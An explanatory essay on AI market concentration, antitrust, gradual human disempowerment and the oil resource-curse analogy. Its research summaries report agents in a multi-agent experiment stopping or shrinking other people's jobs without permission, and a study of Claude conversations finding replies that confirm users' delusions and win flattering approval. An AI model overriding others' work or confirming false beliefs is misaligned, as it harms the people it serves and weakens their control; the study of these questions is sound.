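Open models are free to download, but someone still has to pay for the computers that run them, which reduces the saving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model performed slightly worse than the leading closed model and cost 60 percent as much. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that closed models are getting cheaper too, so their developers have less to fear from open competitors.

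### Who has kept the money so far

If developers already had a strong grip on the market, we would expect them to make large profits. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, even though its revenue was $17 billion, twelve times what it was a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth from the previous quarter. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Much of what customers pay for AI therefore goes to the companies that supply chips and data centres.

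Low prices would be temporary if they depended on subsidies from investors, but subsidies can explain very little of a 13-fold fall in prices, at least at Anthropic. The company could have covered its operating loss by charging about 3 percent more, if customers had bought as much. That loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

The company's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. This is an accounting loss for Anthropic, but the noteholders have gained. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the charge for financing agreements over the first nine months of the year at $94 billion.

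So customers and chip suppliers have received much of the gain in cash, while investors' gains are on paper and rest on the hope of large profits later. 吕 reports that before the shares were listed, some investors were considering valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. A 5 percent return on that would require annual profits of $75 billion, more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Investors must expect enormous growth, an end to the price war, or both.

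### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, this means that

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Railways are the usual example of a natural monopoly, because a second track between two towns costs as much as the first and may carry no extra passengers. Training an AI model is also expensive, while using it to answer one more question is cheap. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals at the time, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had produced models that surpassed the original version.

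Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that the comparison with railways fails and that what matters is the fixed cost relative to the size of the market. They use rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and more than $10 billion in revenue. A market of that size can support several training runs.

They also argue that catching up with the leading AI developer is cheap. The cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so a billion-dollar model would cost $125 million to match two years later. Each further improvement also takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a slightly worse model is far cheaper to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a much better model than GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure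 leaves out the cost of the research that made the cheap training possible, but Goldstein and Salib reply that others can now copy the result without repeating it.

A popular product might still become unbeatable if its users supplied the data to improve it, just as a social network attracts people because their friends already use it. Goldstein and Salib think this matters little for AI now that developers improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Good practice problems come from engineers, not customers. This part of their case is the most likely to go out of date. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers may pull ahead of open ones by training directly on user feedback.

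Goldstein and Salib's own figures still fit the strict definition of a natural monopoly. One firm could train a model and serve everyone for $6 billion, while two firms that split the customers would spend $7 billion. But they show that the extra $1 billion is a small waste. With $13 billion of revenue, which they cite for OpenAI in 2025, customers would be better off if competition from a second firm lowered prices by more than about 8 percent.

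### What could still concentrate the industry

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, where concentration is easiest to find. Nvidia dominates advanced AI chips, and demand for them still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic told investors that it pays significantly more for computing power under short-term contracts than under long-term ones. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, although it or its partners can still withdraw from some of these deals. A newcomer without long-term contracts pays more for each chip-hour, if it can get any. Building its own capacity is also difficult, since a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

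Suppliers also own stakes in their customers. Amazon and Nvidia both invested in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026. A chip maker with a stake in one developer has a reason to supply that developer's rivals last when chips are short. Goldstein and Salib answer that capital always comes from companies that succeeded earlier, and that Microsoft quarrels with OpenAI as often as it cooperates. That is reassuring about who controls OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether chip makers would supply its rivals fairly in a shortage.

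The most serious threat to competition may be AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and AI doubles its rate of progress, roughly the threshold Anthropic set for AI-assisted research. If its rival continues at the old rate, the gap by Raschka's measure grows to 7.5 months after one year and 13.5 months after two. If both double their rate, it shrinks to about six weeks. The outcome depends on whether rivals have equally good AI for their own research. A developer helps them keep up if it sells its best model. If it keeps that model private, outsiders would have trouble noticing, because they can only test what a company releases.

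### How a single supplier would set prices

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country whose firms buy AI from one foreign supplier. The supplier can charge a usage fee for each piece of work and an access fee for using AI at all. Firms compare the usage fee with the cost of employing people. Once many firms have replaced their staff, the displaced workers crowd into other jobs and their wages fall, which makes them cheaper to rehire. The supplier therefore has to keep the usage fee low enough that firms don't rehire them, and it usually sets the fee at that limit.

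Suppose a clerk earns 100 for work that AI can do at a cost of 10 to the supplier, and displaced clerks can earn 70 elsewhere. Without an access fee, the result is:

| | Before AI | Competing AI suppliers | One AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clerk's pay** | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| **Cost of the work to a firm** | 100 | 10 | just under 70 |
| **Supplier's profit on it** | none | 0 | almost 60 |

The clerk's money wage is the same in the last two columns, but it buys different amounts. If clerks spend 30 percent of their income on products made by this work, and prices follow costs, their pay buys about 40 percent more than it did before AI if suppliers compete, and 22 percent less if there is only one supplier. If they spend only 10 percent of their income on these products, their pay buys 12 percent less with competing suppliers and 27 percent less with one. Athey and Scott Morton call it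 "double harm" when workers lose wages because AI is cheap and then lose again because its price goes up.

Access fees keep small firms out, which leaves customers with less choice. Capping only the access fee or only the usage fee does little good, because the supplier can raise the other. If a regulator cut the usage fee from 70 to 20 per unit, a firm that bought 1,000 units would save 50,000, but the supplier could try to recover that amount through the access fee. Athey and Scott Morton recommend regulating both fees and helping displaced people move into work that AI affects less.

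In the model, the supplier's profits leave the country, which is realistic for most of the world. An American supplier's profits stay in the United States but go to shareholders, so the model is still a fair guide for Americans who own no shares.

Jackson and Kanik find that monopoly harms the workers AI replaces less than competition does. In their model, a monopolist charges more for AI than competing suppliers would, which slows its spread. The pay of workers AI can replace, such as translators, is tied to the price of AI, so it falls less. The monopolist displaces fewer translators and hires fewer engineers, which makes wages more equal, but the economy produces less. While AI is just beginning to spread, the monopolist's profits are too small to compensate the workers it displaces, so the government would have to tax engineers as well until those profits grow large enough.

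The two models differ mainly in whether people still do some of the work. While many translators still have jobs, a higher price for AI helps protect those jobs. Once every firm has switched to AI, a higher price only makes products more expensive, without restoring any jobs. A monopoly could therefore ease the early years of automation and do more harm later, though neither model covers both stages in a single economy.

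A well-meaning developer would face the same choice. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculate that a company which values public welfare as well as profit should price AI closer to cost. One that cares most about stable employment should, in the short run, charge even more than would maximise its profit. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.)

### Which competition can antitrust law reach?

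Competition can lower prices, displace workers and weaken safeguards all at once, because companies compete over different things.

When developers compete to sell AI, buyers usually gain. Antitrust law is designed to protect this kind of competition. Authorities can block mergers, forbid contracts that shut out rivals, and investigate investments that give a chip maker a reason to favour one customer. But *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* argues that more competition can make things worse when companies earn their money by watching and manipulating people, because each must then outdo the others at it.

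When firms compete by adopting AI, their customers get lower prices and some of their employees lose their jobs. Antitrust law does almost nothing for those employees, because cutting costs is a normal part of competition, and an agreement among employers to automate less could be illegal. An AI monopoly also wouldn't have the same reason for restraint as the monopolist in the layoff model, because a company that sells AI to other employers doesn't depend on sales to the workers they dismiss.

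Developers also compete to release better models first, and the people this puts at risk may not be customers. Antitrust law can't require a company to test its models, and it may hinder agreements to slow down. The same developers that lower prices also skimp on safety, so a government can't preserve price competition and end the race to release by changing the number of companies. It needs safety rules that apply to all of them.

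Breaking up the leading developers would be expensive, because each new company would have to pay for its own training runs and find its own chips and researchers. In the race model, more teams usually mean more danger. Goldstein and Salib argue that inventors need some temporary market power to recoup their investment. A break-up would also add little competition at present, because there are already several strong developers and open models are a few months behind. Making chip makers sell their stakes in developers would be less disruptive because it would leave the research teams intact, though developers would have to find funding elsewhere.

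Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now. The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, want the government to act before a monopolist is strong enough to resist. Goldstein and Salib have the better evidence about today's market, but waiting is safe only if the authorities could act in time. A big antitrust case takes years, and a developer whose AI speeds up its own research might get far ahead of its rivals in months. Regulators could at least watch for early signs of monopoly, such as profit margins rising while open models fall further behind, and require developers to tell them about unreleased models.

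Licensing the development of advanced AI could hold every developer to the same safety conditions, which antitrust law can't do. But the cost would burden small companies most. Rules that cost $100 million a year to follow would take about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 10 percent of the revenue of a developer that brings in $1 billion a year. Licensing could therefore protect the largest companies from new rivals, unless it applied only to the most capable models or the fees rose with company size.

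Open-weight models are the hardest case. People who download one can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't take it back. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have made dangerous models somewhat harder to obtain, though not those already downloaded or published abroad. It would also have left American customers more dependent on a few closed developers.

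## How could people lose control over decisions without anyone taking it from them?

Even if many AI developers compete, people could lose control because institutions no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues base their theory of gradual disempowerment on this possibility. Companies, governments and the media serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, complaining or taking their money elsewhere. But these institutions also rely on people as workers, buyers, officials and audiences, so they harm themselves if they treat people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance may protect people more than deliberate steering does, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

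Competition could remove that protection one task at a time. A company that replaces one clerk with AI barely changes anyone's bargaining power. After millions of such replacements, people could still strike, boycott and vote, but a strike would stop little work, a boycott would reduce sales only slightly, and elected politicians might need AI systems to draft and explain their laws.

### The economy, culture and the state

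Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and most consumers have money to spend because they can do useful work. A company that wants to grow therefore has to make something people want. If AI systems did most of the work and chose companies' suppliers and investments, more of the economy could consist of firms serving one another's machines. People would still choose what to buy, but their choices would guide less of what the economy produces.

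Several pressures push employers toward automation. A company can copy a trained AI system in minutes, while a person needs years of training. Employers must pay payroll taxes and obey labour laws when they hire people, but they have few such duties when they use AI. Firms and students who expect automation also have a reason to stop investing in human skills, which later leaves firms with little choice but to automate.

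Culture, meaning shared beliefs, customs, art and media, has so far depended on people to pass it on. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community fails. AI could weaken this already weak safeguard by creating and spreading ideas whether or not the people who hold them do well. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

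Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue show what can happen when a government needs taxpayers less. Officials apply the law with some discretion, and they can refuse an order they think is wrong. An AI system that replaced them might apply the rules more consistently and take no bribes, but it would also leave fewer people who could object.

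People usually expect one of these institutions to correct another, as when a government regulates a market. Kulveit and colleagues point out that one institution's influence on another can also do harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Even a successful correction can move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their wages, households can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that has less need of them.

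### Powerless and rich, or powerless and poor

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence over the countries they are part of.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities or lose basic freedoms. This could happen even in a growing economy if AI companies outbid households for land and energy. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 50 on food, rent and heating. If its income doubles to 200 but the cost of those necessities rises to 250, it can't afford them, however cheap entertainment has become.

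People who lose influence might still be provided for. Kulveit and colleagues fear that they would not be, because people without influence could do little to stop their position getting worse. That fear is reasonable, but it also assumes that whoever or whatever has the influence will stop providing for everyone else.

### How a lender could stop deciding

An imaginary lender illustrates how control could shift. It receives 10,000 loan applications a year. An AI system recommends a decision on each, and a loan officer reads the file and decides. This review costs 30 euros per application, or 300,000 euros a year. The officers catch 150 wrongful refusals a year, and each of those loans earns the lender 500 euros, so the review brings in 75,000 euros. A wrongful refusal would cost an applicant 5,000 euros on average, so the same corrections save applicants 750,000 euros. The review is worth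 far more than it costs if we count both the lender and the applicants, but the lender loses 225,000 euros a year on it.

A lender with comfortable profits might, on principle, keep having loan officers review every application. Then a rival drops this review, answers applicants in a minute instead of three days, and cuts its interest rates. The first lender starts to lose customers, so its managers tell officers to read only the doubtful cases, which the AI system selects. A year later they end the review entirely and give appeals to a second AI system. Each step makes business sense, and nobody sets out to take power away from the officers or the applicants.

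Control can shift before the lender changes any rule. Officers who read every file closely might change 5 in 100 of the system's recommendations. If they come to trust the system and read only one file in five, they would change 1 in 100, though they would still sign every decision. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues more generally that a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. Testing the system's advice at launch can't establish how much power it will have, because that depends on how much people later come to trust it.

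Applicants could in principle save the review. It is worth 75 euros to the average applicant and costs the lender 22.50 euros after counting the extra loans, so a lender that kept it could charge for it and still attract customers. But applicants can't see how often a lender wrongly refuses people, and few expect it to happen to them. If a public body published each lender's error rate, competition might lead lenders to keep the review.

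A regulator could also order lenders to bring back their loan officers. After a few years, however, the experienced officers have left and nobody has trained successors, so reversing the change gets more expensive every year. Sienicki and Sienicki fear that it will become impossible, but a determined government could still pay for it.

### Did institutions ever serve people that well?

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, though they don't claim these institutions are just. Even "fairly aligned" would be a generous description of institutions for much of history. Slave economies depended completely on human labour, yet treated the workers with extreme cruelty. An economy's dependence on workers protects them only if they can refuse to work, leave or vote.

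Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They answer that even the worst regimes needed people to run them, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. The theory can still hold if this dependence gave people only minimal protection, which AI would then remove.

People can also do well without an employer who needs them. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, which is evidence that people don't always have to be useful to be treated well. But pensioners once worked, and both they and the workers who expect to grow old themselves can vote. We therefore can't tell from this example how a society would treat people if hardly anyone had ever had a job.

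### Would loyal AI advisers prevent it?

Even clever and loyal AI systems might not prevent this by warning their owners. The lender's AI adviser could give an excellent warning and still recommend dropping the review, because the lender would lose customers by keeping it. Firms in the layoff trap also foresee the damage and automate anyway. The adviser also has no duty to put applicants first, because it is loyal to the lender.

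This is why Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system follow its user's intentions isn't enough. Every system could do its job properly while the economy as a whole moved away from what people want.

AI advisers could do more good by making it cheaper for people to act together. Suppose 100 borrowers each lose 10 euros to an unfair charge, and a legal challenge costs 500 euros. No borrower would pay for it alone. If their advisers found one another and split the bill, each borrower would pay 5 euros and get 10 back. A borrower would gain even more by letting the others pay, so the advisers would need a way to bind their users to the deal. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that represent people's interests, and tools for collective bargaining. These may be the most hopeful answer to their theory, although a large lender could afford more and better delegates than its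 borrowers.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that societies would slide into disempowerment with so little resistance. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the belief that technology drives history and people merely adjust. He holds that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it, an image he borrows from the historian Alex Roland. But the theory doesn't require technology to force anyone. The lender can keep its officers, but it loses customers if it does. Kulveit and colleagues also believe that people can still change course.

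Jedlička also objects that every feedback loop in the theory makes matters worse. Real societies also have loops that slow change, as when layoffs cause protests that lead to new laws. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss such checks and explain how each could fail or shift the burden elsewhere. Jedlička has the stronger argument, because showing that a check can fail is much easier than showing that it usually will, and Kulveit and colleagues haven't estimated how strong the checks are.

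Jedlička points to past resistance: English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. He adds that the people AI threatens now are often highly skilled and may organise better than earlier workers could. The best reply is that the power to resist depends on timing. Film studios still needed writers in 2023, so a strike could hurt them, but an employer loses little from a strike by people whose work machines can already do. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance is likely, but it would be most effective early on, when people have the least to complain about.

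Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global, whereas Jedlička expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly than either. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries that limit AI may fall behind, so people could have the least say in the most powerful economies. This reply is strong where military power is at stake, but weaker for a rich, secure country that would accept slower growth. Such a country could also show others that limits work.

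Jedlička's title refers to his idea of a "social singularity", a social upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Widespread fear of AI could instead prevent what people fear, by leading them to restrict the technology. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably welcome this effect from their warning. But an alarming rumour sets off a bank run, and customers have no comparable prompt to revolt when their lender becomes a little faster and a little less answerable.

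Jedlička accepts that an upheaval could fail and strengthen those already in power, and that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out. His critique suggests that a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would still be in control after a turbulent one.

### People who hand decisions to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Anthropic gives the example of someone thinking of leaving a job. Claude might mislead them about their chances elsewhere, lead them to care more about pay than they normally do, or write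 an application letter that misrepresents their reasons.

The researchers couldn't observe people's lives, so they mainly measured a conversation's potential to have these effects. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a forgiving standard on a four-level scale.

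| Type of potential | A severe case | How often severe |
|---|---|---|
| **False beliefs** | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a conspiracy | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| **Borrowed value judgements** | A user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Delegated actions** | A user lets Claude make decisions across many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but at the same rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day that carry a severe risk of false beliefs.

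Users asked Claude what they should do or say and usually accepted the answer, so it seldom had to persuade them. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their agency while Claude goes along with it. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018 percent of conversations and adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent. The true figures are probably higher, since people may never return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

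The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change of topics can't explain all of the increase. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the group may have changed over that period. Also, as models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about mistakes become rarer, so every other kind of conversation makes up more of the sample.

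Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more approval than average. Users who showed signs of having acted against their values gave less approval than average, but those who had adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied. A company that encourages users to think for themselves could therefore lose them to a more flattering competitor. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Picking the highest-scoring answer from as many as 32 did not much change how common disempowering replies were, so this part of training neither created nor corrected the problem.

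The study doesn't compare Claude's advice with advice from friends, websites or horoscopes, so we can't tell whether users would have judged better without Claude. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two researchers were at Anthropic, which sells Claude. The team therefore had reasons both to exaggerate the problem and to play it down.

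The larger theory is about institutions, but Sharma and colleagues suggest how their data on individuals could connect to it. People who work with AI may outcompete those who work without it, and if they pass on its judgements without examining them, their work could drift from human values before anyone loses a job. The loan officer who signs without reading would be an example. But the study filtered out purely technical tasks, and it doesn't count lost skills as disempowerment unless the loss affects a person's judgement or values. A company that handed all its programming to Claude would hardly show up in the data, although this is the kind of replacement that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

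### When everyone has a loyal agent

An experiment comes closer to the question of whether loyalty to each user is enough. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave AI agents 77 office and household tasks in which several people had to share something scarce. Sometimes a single agent served everyone. In other runs each person had a separate agent, and the agents could usually send one another messages. The table gives results for the model Claude Opus 5, where 100 percent is the best possible outcome:

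| What people shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | A remedy that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A computing budget** | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value; groups of 4 and 8 then beat the single agent |
| **A queue for adding code to a program** | 92% | 81% | A lead agent and a known order of priority: 97% |
| **A clinic's calendar** | 84% | 71% | Firm rules on booking urgent patients: 95% |

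In a fourth setting, agents ordered meals or booked trips for a group in which one person had a special request. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The person's agent nearly always passed the request on, but the agent placing the order often hadn't received it in time. Making agents read their messages before they could order fixed 73 percent of Opus 5's failed attempts, compared with 46 percent from simply rerunning the task.

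Larger groups did worse partly because agents left the work to others. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group can get more done while its members lose control over their own affairs.

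Agents can also fail by making choices that are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose where to send their requests and could complete at most eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised one Gemini model's average from 5.0 to 7.25 completed jobs, while giving all nine the same number had little effect. The different numbers probably helped because they gave otherwise identical agents a reason to choose differently. They didn't help Claude Haiku, whose agents all made the same choice every time.

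These experiments support the narrow claim that agents that each behave well can produce a bad result together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues warn of a related danger, that agents trained to behave well individually may complete unethical or illegal tasks as a group. But Paliskara and colleagues measured how well the work turned out, not whether people lost the power to change it. A user whose agent failed could have stepped in the next morning. Paliskara and colleagues also didn't compare the agents with human assistants, who forget to read messages too.

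Simple rules closed most of the gap, which gives the theory's critics some encouragement. But Paliskara and colleagues caution that nobody may be able to impose such rules where agents from different companies meet by chance. The most successful arrangements also often put one agent in charge. That suits a shared calendar, but an economy run this way would concentrate power as defenders of competition fear.

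### What direct evidence would look like

Researchers would have to follow institutions for years to test the larger theory. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money the systems spend without supervision, and how complicated laws become. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up authority, and it calls for a formal definition. RAND's count of decisive coalitions partly provides one.

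Researchers could record how often the imaginary lender's officers change a recommendation, how often appeals succeed, and whether the staff could handle a week's applications without the AI. If officers made fewer changes each year, they might have stopped thinking, or the AI might be making fewer mistakes. The lender could find out which by planting errors among the recommendations and counting how many the officers catch.

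## Would governments still answer to citizens whose work they no longer need?

Kulveit and colleagues fear that, as part of gradual disempowerment, governments could come to need their citizens very little. People who can withhold taxes, work or military service have leverage, which gives rulers reasons other than kindness to please them. If political voice rests mainly on this leverage, citizens could keep the vote while their governments had less and less reason to respect it.

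### Why the rich let the poor vote

In the nineteenth century, the rich minorities who ran most Western countries gave poorer men the vote, although they knew poorer voters would want higher taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that the rich feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise of future redistribution.

In their model, the poor can revolt successfully only in some years, such as during a depression or after a lost war. The rich can respond by handing over money in those years or by giving up power for good, but the poor know that the money will stop when the threat of revolt passes.

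Suppose four-fifths of the people are poor and earn 50 a year each, while the average income is 100. The government can collect at most 40 percent of all income, which it shares out equally. Poor people with the vote would choose that rate and end up with 70 each. A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave the poor to divide the rest, at 62.5 each. If the rich pay only when a revolt could succeed, a poor person gets 70 in those years and 50 in the others. The table shows what each outcome is worth as a steady yearly income, starting in a dangerous year and counting each later year at 90 percent of the one before:

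| Outcome for a poor person | Worth per year |
|---|---|
| No vote and no payments | 50 |
| Payments under threat, with a 1 in 4 chance of danger each year | 56.5 |
| Revolution | 62.5 |
| Payments under threat, with a 3 in 4 chance of danger each year | 65.5 |
| The vote | 70 |

The rich can keep the peace with payments and hold on to power only if the threat of revolution is frequent. If it is rare, the poor prefer revolution to payments, and the rich can prevent it only by extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Britain and France extended the vote, while Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before real democracy.

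The history fits the model fairly well. Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, said he introduced electoral reform in 1831 "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Germany's old rulers accepted democracy after the First World War, when army units were in revolt. But fear of revolution does not explain every extension of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changing social values, and point out that it had little effect on how much the rich paid.

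The model gives less support to fears about AI than it first seems to, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote back. In the model, the poor would go on voting for high taxes even if AI made revolution impossible. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption that the vote is permanent by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties, but excluding them could become easier if a government no longer needed them. France shows that it was not always hard. All adult Frenchmen gained the vote after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and a coup followed a year later.

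The model also gives people a reason to be wary of accepting money instead of power. A government might introduce a universal basic income to calm unrest, then cut it once AI had made unrest harmless to the government.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI with income from oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and needs little tax from its citizens' work, so its rulers gain little by educating them. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to have the same effect on governments and companies. For example, parents might still want human teachers, but a government that earned nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

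They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022. By their figures, oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They would treat a shift toward similar reliance on AI companies as a sign that the curse had begun. This can only be a rough warning, since Norway is among the best-governed countries despite its oil revenue.

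Resource wealth doesn't always leave people poor. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on the use of AI models, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine describe Oman quite differently, citing a comparison with Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, early deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

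Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil money spend it on their people when they fear revolt. The threat of revolt therefore helped Omanis even though their ruler had little need for their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work under advanced AI, because a ruler could detect opponents early and use armed drones against an uprising. They also note that a ruler who shares wealth out of fear can always go back to repression.

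### What oil has done to democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for differences in income, religion and past government. Relying on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not, which makes sense because farming employs many people and brings governments less money.

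The damage was greatest in poor countries. Ross calculated the effect of an oil find worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people. The country would lose 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

Ross found evidence for two explanations involving leverage. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, and they can spend more on the military. Countries that raised more of their revenue from ordinary taxes were more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil on democracy by only 17 percent. His measure of ordinary taxes also includes company taxes, so we can't use it to judge how a government would behave if it depended on taxes from a few AI companies.

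Countries with and without oil may differ in ways that such comparisons miss. One solution is to compare each country with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he did this. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) applied the same approach to data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy.

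*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments seized the industry or negotiated better terms. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. Lall filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and also found a resource curse only after governments had taken control of the money.

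Countries that are running out of oil provide another test. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries past their peak in production. Ten years later, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in many places, but after 15 years these countries' democracy scores had also risen by 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, and protests for democracy became more common. We would expect this if governments had to bargain with citizens again, although some other event around the peak could have contributed.

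Political scientists still disagree about whether there is a general resource curse, but *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, by Schmoll and Swenson, reports substantial evidence that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments stay in power. That is a narrower claim than that oil wealth destroys democracies, and the difference matters for most of the countries where people now debate AI.

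### Norway had its institutions first

Norway is the standard counterexample to the resource curse. Companies discovered its first big oil field in 1969, and production began on 15 June 1971, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway's oil history in 5 minutes*. Eight days earlier, a parliamentary committee had issued a list later known as the ten oil commandments. The first was national control of all operations at sea, according to the company history site Equinor Industriminne. Norway founded a state oil company the next year and later put much of its oil income into a sovereign wealth fund.

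Norway was ready for this because it had been a stable democracy since 1905. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, also credits capable officials, low corruption, good courts and a critical press, and he is unsure how far other countries could copy Norway's approach. In *Avoiding the resource curse?*, Sanders and Sandvik (2015) trace the country's firm regulation of natural resources back to about 1900.

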